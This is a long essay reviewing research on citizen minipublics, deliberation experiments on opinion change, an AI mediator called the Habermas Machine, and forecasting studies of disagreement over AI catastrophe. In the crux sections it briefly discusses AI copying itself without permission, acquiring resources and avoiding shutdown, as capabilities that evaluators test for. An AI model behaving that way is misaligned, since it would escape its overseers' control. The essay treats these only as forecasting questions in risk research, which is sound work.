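Famous assemblies are a poor guide to typical ones, so the political scientists Vincent Jacquet and Ramon van der Does collected the research on all of them. They use the term "minipublic" for a group of ordinary citizens chosen to resemble the population. The term covers citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries, consensus conferences and deliberative polls.

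For Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, a database search for English-language research published before 2019 found 1,455 publications. Of these, 394 were really about minipublics, and 131 of those discussed effects on policy. The 131 fall into three overlapping groups:

| Question | Publications |
|---|---|
| Did decisions match the recommendations? | 105 |
| Did politicians, officials or the media take notice? | 128 |
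| Did the way of making policy change for good? | 16 |

A match between participants' preferences and later policy is the easiest thing to find, but it does not prove influence. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, policy followed the participants' preferences, yet a close study of the decision traced it to bargaining between politicians and interest groups. Deliberation can also influence government without visibly changing the policy under discussion. Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people had no visible effect on policy for such transplants, but researchers who interviewed officials a decade later found that the health department had learned from the juries how to consult the public and had made such consultation standard practice.

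The best evidence on which proposals survive comes from a related field. Jacquet and Van der Does cite a study of 571 proposals from 39 local participation schemes in Spain. A proposal's chances depended mainly on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy and how much local support it had. This suggests that governments mostly adopt what they could easily have done anyway. In a Belgian case in *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023), Julien Vrydagh compared policy-makers' positions before a minipublic with their decisions after it, and found that they were more likely to take up ideas that already fitted their own agenda.

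Evidence about the wider public is thinner still. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) found only 60 studies of whether effects on participants last or whether other citizens are affected at all. It describes the evidence on most such effects as tentative, though a few findings were consistent. In Oregon, a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet, and people who read the page tend to vote differently from people who don't. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 attracted wide press coverage and some attention in parliament, but most of the public never heard of it. The difference is probably that every Oregon voter gets the page in the post.

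These reviews have weaknesses that their compilers mostly admit. They count publications, so an assembly that ten researchers wrote about counts ten times as much as one that a single researcher studied. They leave out work in other languages, and the three reviews that stop at 2018 cannot cover the French conventions. Jacquet and van der Does (2020), in *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, add that researchers have mostly studied short-term effects because those are the easiest to study. Jacquet and colleagues also note that many scholars of these bodies are among their keenest advocates, and that the field neglects failures. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* finds that we do not know enough to draw robust conclusions.

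### Whether the policy was better

Everything so far concerns influence. An assembly could have great influence and still make policy worse, for instance by persuading a government to adopt a popular measure that fails. Jacquet and colleagues separate influence from policy quality, and point out that calling a policy "better" requires a standard, such as whether it solves the problem at a reasonable cost.

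Nicolas Jager made the most serious attempt to measure quality, in a chapter of the same book. He used 153 published case studies of environmental decisions in which citizens of Western democracies took part directly. Three people read each case and estimated what would probably have happened if existing trends had continued. They then scored the decision from −4, the worst environmental outcome anyone could expect, to +4, the best achievable. They also scored how far the participants represented the public, how well they deliberated and how much they shaped the decision.

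The average decision scored 0.91 on the environmental scale, a little greener than business as usual. Decisions were greener where participants had more influence, by about a third of a point for each extra point of influence on a scale from 0 to 4, before counting indirect effects. Good deliberation mattered mainly because it brought participants' views closer together, and closer views were associated with greener decisions. Participants also learned a lot from deliberating, but this learning alone had no clear link to the quality of the decision.

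This is useful but far from proof that assemblies improve policy. Most of the cases were hearings, committees and public meetings, and few if any chose their members by lot. Officials may also give citizens more influence when they already want a greener result. Jager left out decisions made without citizens, so we can't tell from the 0.91 whether citizens did better than officials would have done alone. The coders judged the content of each decision, not its effect on the river or forest. Above all, the scale counts greener decisions as better. That is reasonable for an environmental agency, but a farmer or a factory owner might rate the greener decisions lower.

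France's climate convention had a target, the 40% cut in emissions. On 1 July 2021, weeks before the Climate and Resilience Act became law, France's highest administrative court found that the government was not on course to meet that target and ordered it to take further measures. So the policy that followed the convention was inadequate by the convention's own target, though the members can answer that the policy they proposed was never tried.

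Nobody has a comparable standard for abortion. The Irish law has survived several changes of prime minister, and no large party campaigns to restore the amendment, which suggests the settlement is stable. Doctors reported 6,666 abortions in 2019, the first year of the new service, and just over 10,000 in 2023. Opponents see the harm they predicted. Supporters reply that in 2015 only 26 women had a legal abortion in Ireland, but 3,451 travelled to Britain for one and an uncounted number took illegal pills. Both sides accept these figures, which give neither a reason to change its mind.

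## Experiments on how group discussion changes opinions

Ireland's assembly recorded its members' opinions only at the end, and South Korea's committee had no control group, so neither case shows how much discussion itself changes minds. Several experiments have measured this, with seemingly conflicting results. In Colorado in 2005, people who discussed politics in small groups became more extreme. In Dallas in 2019, Republicans and Democrats who discussed politics for a weekend moved closer together and disliked each other less. The organisers chose and ran the groups differently, and two Finnish experiments help show which differences mattered.

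### Like-minded groups, with and without rules

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group had about six members, all from the same city, and spent about 15 minutes discussing each of three subjects: global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups tried to agree on an answer, and members recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

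According to *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, discussion homogenises a group when it narrows the spread of opinion, and polarises it when it moves the average opinion closer to the nearer extreme. Either effect can occur without the other, but both occurred in the Colorado groups.

The sample of sixty-three people is small, but the result is hard to explain away. The news that week cannot have caused it, because the two cities moved in opposite directions. People chosen for their strong views also tend to look more moderate when researchers question them again, because some overstated their opinion the first time. This effect, called regression to the mean, would have made the shift in Colorado look smaller.

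In 2012 a team of Finnish political scientists tested whether like-minded groups would still polarise under the rules of a deliberative poll. They surveyed people in the Turku region about immigration, scored each person's views from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most welcoming), and left out those near the middle. A total of 207 invitees came for a day. Some sat in groups of about eight who all leaned the same way, and others in groups of four opponents and four supporters of immigration. Everyone received a factual briefing. Each group had a trained moderator, written rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and more than three hours to talk.

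Opponents in mixed groups changed most, from an average of 4.3 to 6.1. Opponents who talked only to one another also became more welcoming, by 0.7 points, whereas the theory of group polarisation predicts that they would become less welcoming. Supporters in mixed groups did not change. Supporters who talked only to one another became slightly more welcoming, the only sign of polarisation.

These results are less striking when compared with the control group, 369 people who had also volunteered but only filled in the surveys. The opponents among them became more welcoming by 0.5 points and the supporters less welcoming by 0.5, probably because of regression to the mean. A day of talking to fellow opponents therefore added only about 0.2 points to the change seen in the control group. The groups of opponents had moved further by a follow-up survey three weeks later, but the control group did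 not take that survey. The polarisation among like-minded supporters was larger than it looked, because supporters in the control group became less welcoming. The experiment shows that like-minded opponents did not become less welcoming under these conditions, but it gives much weaker evidence that the discussion made them more welcoming.

The first Finnish experiment could not show whether the briefing, the moderators or the rules made the difference. A second came closer by having 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of Swedish, the country's other official language, in like-minded groups. Some groups had discussion rules and a facilitator, and others had neither. The groups without them tended to polarise, and the groups with them did so less. This is the best evidence that the way organisers run a discussion matters, because the groups were like-minded in both conditions.

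The Finnish groups also lacked a camp's shared identity, which strengthens polarisation. Their members were strangers, and the researchers in the immigration experiment never told them that everyone in the room leaned the same way. A moderator might achieve much less at a meeting of campaigners.

### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

In September 2019 James Fishkin helped to run a weekend deliberative poll called "America in One Room", described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). The survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States, of whom 523 finished, and a control group of 844 who answered the same questions at home. Participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, with the format's usual briefing, moderators and competing experts. They privately rated every proposal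 from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen the other, and most people in each party who took a position were on the same side as those at their party's extreme. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant on 19, including one proposal on which the gap barely narrowed but both parties ended up in favour. The table gives average ratings for five of the 26.

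| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of public investment in clean energy | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

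Among the biggest shifts, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%. But averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell by only about a quarter, from 3.9 points to 3.0.

Fishkin and colleagues counted 21 of the 26 proposals on which only one party moved towards the centre. On four of the five immigration proposals, Democrats moved further from the centre, and the gap shrank only because Republicans moved a greater distance in the same direction. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised at the start.

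Participants who had started at 0 or 10 also became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Part of that was inevitable, since someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes, so the weekend affected people with strong opinions too.

Affective polarisation also fell. On a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Ratings rose most among people with the most extreme policy views. These are large effects for a weekend, though both parties' ratings of each other were still low.

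Fishkin and colleagues explain the warmer feelings with an old theory about prejudice, which holds that contact between hostile groups reduces dislike if the members have equal status, a shared task and the support of whoever runs the meeting. In Dallas the shared task was writing questions for the experts. The theory also fits the results of a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, after which Protestants and Catholics each rated the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

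One explanation for the changes in opinion is that people who expect to justify their views to others are motivated to get things right, while people among friends are motivated to defend their side. The Colorado groups had almost nothing that might have encouraged them to get things right. They had no briefing, no moderator and nobody from the other city, and they had to agree on an answer.

Studies that test these elements separately suggest that information alone changes opinions little. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the briefing hardly changed their opinions, and the machine-learning researchers whom Field surveyed barely changed theirs after reading a single text about AI risk. The mix of opinions in a group matters more. In the Finnish immigration experiment, every group had the same rules and briefing, yet opponents of immigration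 shifted more than twice as far when half the group disagreed with them.

### What remained a year later

NORC surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend but was back to 4.0 by July. Measured against the control group, the participants' policy views showed no clear lasting effect of the weekend. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had mostly faded too.

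Participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to advise a government, because the useful result is what a well-informed sample thought at the time. That is a good defence of deliberative polls as consultation, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes a weekend of discussion will make rival camps less hostile, since they would have to repeat it every few months.

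Fishkin and colleagues did find one large difference that lasted. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 59.5% to 31.3%, while the control group preferred him by 44.6% to 40.8%. Biden's lead was 24 points larger among participants, a surprisingly large effect for a weekend a year earlier, but some of that gap existed before anyone arrived in Dallas. The participants included about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans than the control group, and their policy views were already a third of a point more liberal.

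To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues predicted each participant's vote from their starting characteristics, using the pattern in the control group. Participants with middling to mildly liberal views were more likely to back Biden than the model predicted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and thought their own opinions more worth hearing. In their analysis of how the weekend affected votes, participants' changes of opinion in Dallas accounted for only about two points of Biden's support. The increase in political engagement is more believable than the effect on the result, since engagement was significantly linked to whether people voted but, in most of the analyses, not to whom they preferred.

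### An AI mediator

The Dallas weekend needed flights, hotels, moderators and experts for 523 people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to get similar results in an hour online, without the participants talking to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

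A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, reasons for it. A language model then drafts many candidate statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model predicts from each member's paragraph how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

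The members themselves then rank the statements that do best in this simulated election. Each member writes a private criticism of the winner. The models use the criticisms to draft revised statements, the members rank those, and then they choose between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the human mediator. Mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

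The machine had a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The human mediators were ordinary participants who worked alone and could not revise their statements in response to criticism. A professional facilitator might have done better than the machine. Tessler and colleagues also report in their summary that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for fairness, but their detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The judges did find the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view.

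Participants' own opinions moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In the surveys after each round, participants reported no change of view in 60% of answers and a move towards the group in 30%.

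In another set of groups, 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation was responsible for the convergence. But these comparison groups never held a conversation, so the experiment does not compare the machine with an ordinary moderated discussion. There was also some sign that groups converged in the same way when the human mediator's statement won. Convergence may depend on a good summary of common ground, whoever writes it.

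The machine's first drafts gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group, which averaged 29%, and its revised drafts gave them 36%. Participants preferred the revised drafts about two-thirds of the time. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to match the British population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain from 39% to 51%. Opinions about Brexit, the most entrenched issue on the list, did not change. These 200 people were the study's only representative sample. Most of its 5,734 participants came from an online platform for paid research, although *The Almost Intelligent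 Revolution* (2026), an overview of AI in public deliberation, describes them all as representative.

Critics have mainly objected to the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never said people should organise a discussion in order to reach consensus. A system that rewards statements everybody can endorse may discourage people from working out what they really disagree about. The same review cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choices about training data and voting methods build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had already addressed Volpe's point, writing that a group can endorse a statement that records its disagreement if members think the statement is fair.

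The blog post *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by the system's designers, partly agrees. It concedes that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a policy they support on paper may fail later without them. This matters for hostile camps because the warmer feelings in Dallas probably came from spending three days with the other side, and the Habermas Machine removes that contact by design.

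The designers also worry that statements meant to satisfy thousands of people would be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then repeating the process among groups of tables, so that residents could check each stage. The language model in the experiments was already dated when the study appeared, and a current one would presumably write better statements. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants would still have to spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion went on.

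### Who takes part, and whom they might want to please

People who attend these events differ from people who don't. In the Finnish immigration experiment, the organisers invited equal numbers of supporters and opponents of immigration to the final event. About 66% of the supporters came but only 47% of the opponents, and the opponents who stayed away were more hostile to immigration than those who came. The American participants had more formal education than the control group. We don't know how deliberation would affect people who refuse the invitation, who may matter most in a dispute between camps.

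In the Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to discussion or to a control group. This makes the comparison between the groups fair, but everyone in both groups was willing to spend a day discussing immigration, so the results may not apply to people who would have declined.

Some participants may also have said what they thought the organisers wanted to hear. Opinions on immigration became more welcoming in Finland, in Dallas and in Tessler's online assembly, and university or company researchers ran all three. The Finnish researchers thought a wish to please was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the surveys were anonymous and opponents of immigration in the like-minded groups kept becoming more welcoming after they went home. They suggested instead that some arguments against immigration are hard to make aloud to people who expect reasons. This effect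 is hard to distinguish from a wish to please, and it would change some people's opinions and lead others to keep quiet out of politeness.

The American results are harder to explain this way. If participants had been trying to please liberal academics, Democrats would not have dropped their support for the savings bonds or become less supportive of a $15 minimum wage.

### Agreement and accuracy

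Most of these experiments would count a discussion as successful if participants endorse a shared statement, their opinions move closer together, and the statement includes the minority's concern, even if its conclusion is wrong. For example, suppose five neighbours disagree about whether a contaminated well is safe to drink from. Four think it is, and the fifth has seen a laboratory report showing that it is not. After discussion, their opinions are closer together, and all five endorse a statement that the water is probably fine but should be tested more often.

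Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Their online assembly also left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

The Finnish experiment measured knowledge as well as opinion. Participants answered 43% of the immigration questions correctly before the discussion and 63% afterwards, with similar gains in mixed and like-minded groups. But they improved on the questions that the briefing covered, so they seem to have learned more from the organisers' slides than from one another. Among opponents of immigration, those who learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than those who learned less. Participants became more welcoming on average, but their gains in knowledge do not seem to have caused this.

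Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, use the same Finnish data to compare participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two groups did not differ in social background, knowledge or emotional profile, so it would be wrong to assume that only the less thoughtful participants polarised. Lindell and colleagues dispute the view, common among researchers, that a move to the middle is a sign that deliberation worked and a move to the extreme is a sign that it failed.

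Moderation is the right response to new evidence only if the truth lies near the middle. If AI is as dangerous as the safety camp believes, well-informed sceptics should become much more worried, and a discussion that moved everyone to moderate concern would leave the whole group underestimating the risk. If the sceptics are right, the group would end up overestimating it.

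## Structured argument between forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

The voters whose opinions shifted in Dallas had one weekend to discuss 47 policies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, gave people who disagree about AI catastrophe months to argue about a much narrower question. It rewarded good arguments and, in a second study, had participants explain the other side's case. Most of them could explain that case well, but their estimates barely converged.

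### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In its posts on X, it counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting competitions. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

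Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. They could not reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they also rewarded the participants who came closest to predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast.

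The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasion.

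Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the ratio between the two groups' medians from about nine to six. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

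The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried than the rest. Among AI experts, the best fifth put the probability of extinction at 0.24%. But that group had only five people, and the superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting one another. Many of them already knew how their colleagues thought.

Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of whether argument changes minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also considering a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test this objection.

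### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

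The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned three specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one only corrected a typing error.

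The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared the day before the project ended. One of these three made the largest change, from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% without becoming more optimistic about keeping control of AI. That person had given more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people survive, which the study did not count as a catastrophe.

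Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. This matters less than usual because there was so little change to explain.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. To check, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics described the concerned case much as its supporters did, saying that AI is improving quickly, nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and competition makes companies careless. The concerned participants described the sceptical case equally well, saying that many things would have to go wrong at once, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for extinction are mostly theoretical.

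A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' main point is that disaster is unlikely because it requires a long chain of failures. The omitted argument applies the same reasoning to survival, which would be unlikely if it required a long chain of successes. Someone who has not understood this has missed much of the disagreement. However, only one concerned participant listed the argument in the survey, though others made it during the discussions.

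Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because being able to list someone's arguments is a low standard of understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

### How much a crux is worth

The two sides may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some event in the next few years should bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, such as whether two major powers would declare war on each other. For each question, every participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it occurred.

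The institute measured a crux by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer should improve a person's forecast on average. If an answer moves the person's probability from *p* to *q*, the improvement is *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), using base-10 logarithms. The value of information is the average improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

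In an invented example, Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, a laboratory will catch an AI copying itself without permission. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 18%. Updating would improve her expected logarithmic score (base 10) by about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0006 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.0020. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by 0.217, so resolving the self-copying crux would give her, on average, a little under 1% of that improvement.

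The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer should bring two people. Ben, a sceptic, puts the catastrophe at 0.1% and the copying at 5%. He would go up to 0.5% if it happened and down to about 0.08% if it didn't. The gap between Ana and Ben is now 19.9 percentage points. It would widen to 27.5 points if the AI copied itself and narrow to 17.9 if it didn't. The institute weights the two cases by a compromise between the two people's probabilities, here about 10%. The expected gap is then 18.9 points, so the crux should close it by one point. (The institute measures disagreement in logarithmic units, but percentage points show the idea.)

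All of that narrowing comes from the case in which nothing happens and Ana lowers her estimate a little. It also depends on giving Ben's doubts some weight. By Ana's own probabilities, her average estimate after 2030 is still 20%, so she has no reason to expect to end up closer to Ben.

### The best crux

The best real crux worked the same way. It was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant and reported the median pair under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

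| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts of catastrophe to shrink by 1.22 points, or 5.35%. A plain weighted average of the gaps with and without the finding gives a fall of about one point. The 1.22 figure seems to come from applying the paper's logarithmic percentage to the 22.7 points, but either way about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

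A better crux might not exist, for several reasons. An event before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. And if a single question could settle the matter, two people who gave similar odds on it would not disagree so much about the risk. The study did not measure how people's views would change if several surprising things happened together, which might narrow the disagreement more than any one of them would.

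Each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds by 2030. For the sceptics this meant superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group it meant well-known alignment researchers, who work on giving AI safe goals, becoming less worried. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. O'Connor and Weatherall simulated this kind of selective trust, and here it was measured in a real dispute. News of the researchers' opinions would therefore be expected to widen the gap, because the concerned participants would react to it and the sceptics would mostly ignore it.

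Some popular subjects of debate made poor cruxes. Median participants on both sides said that faster American economic growth, AI-written academic papers and compulsory testing of AI systems would not change their estimates. Participants disagreed about the effect of explosive growth, which they defined as the world economy expanding by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference.

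These numbers could easily change with more thought, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the cruxes. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, their median estimate was a 37% chance of catastrophe if those disasters happened. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

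### The long run, and what counts as evidence

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields was very likely by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar odds that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

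| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The study's headline agreement comes from the last row, where the concerned group put the chance of disaster at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The columns are medians, so they do not add up to 100%.) The sceptics expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They expected a long delay between clever software and machines that could manage without people, because robots lag behind, some tasks are hard to automate and societies adopt new technology slowly.

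The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the two sides agree on a total but differ widely on its parts. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting centuries ahead, either. But the agreement does show that the sceptics were not complacent. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

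The last explanation was that the two sides disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and asked why something more intelligent than us would treat us better. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

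As in Freeborn's model, background beliefs would then account for the split. However, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation least. They inferred it from what participants wrote, and did not check whether the same people reason differently about climate change or pandemics. One reader on the forum suspected that the concerned group might trust long chains of theory only when the subject was AI. Another thought the difference came from the position the group was defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. A third argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% without losing much.

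*Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), in December 2025. Its subtitle, "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", is more pessimistic than the original report's, which included the phrase "potential and pitfalls".

### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters expected an AI to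 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI. It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because the collaboration's sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. However, it does weaken the sceptics' argument that everything takes longer than enthusiasts think.

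At least one of the 2030 cruxes has now been resolved: whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* In 2023 the median sceptic had given such a result a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics' forecast was slightly closer. But this was a very poor crux, because a solution was never likely to bring the two sides together. The sceptics had said it would put their estimate of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group had said it would leave them, if anything, a little less worried.

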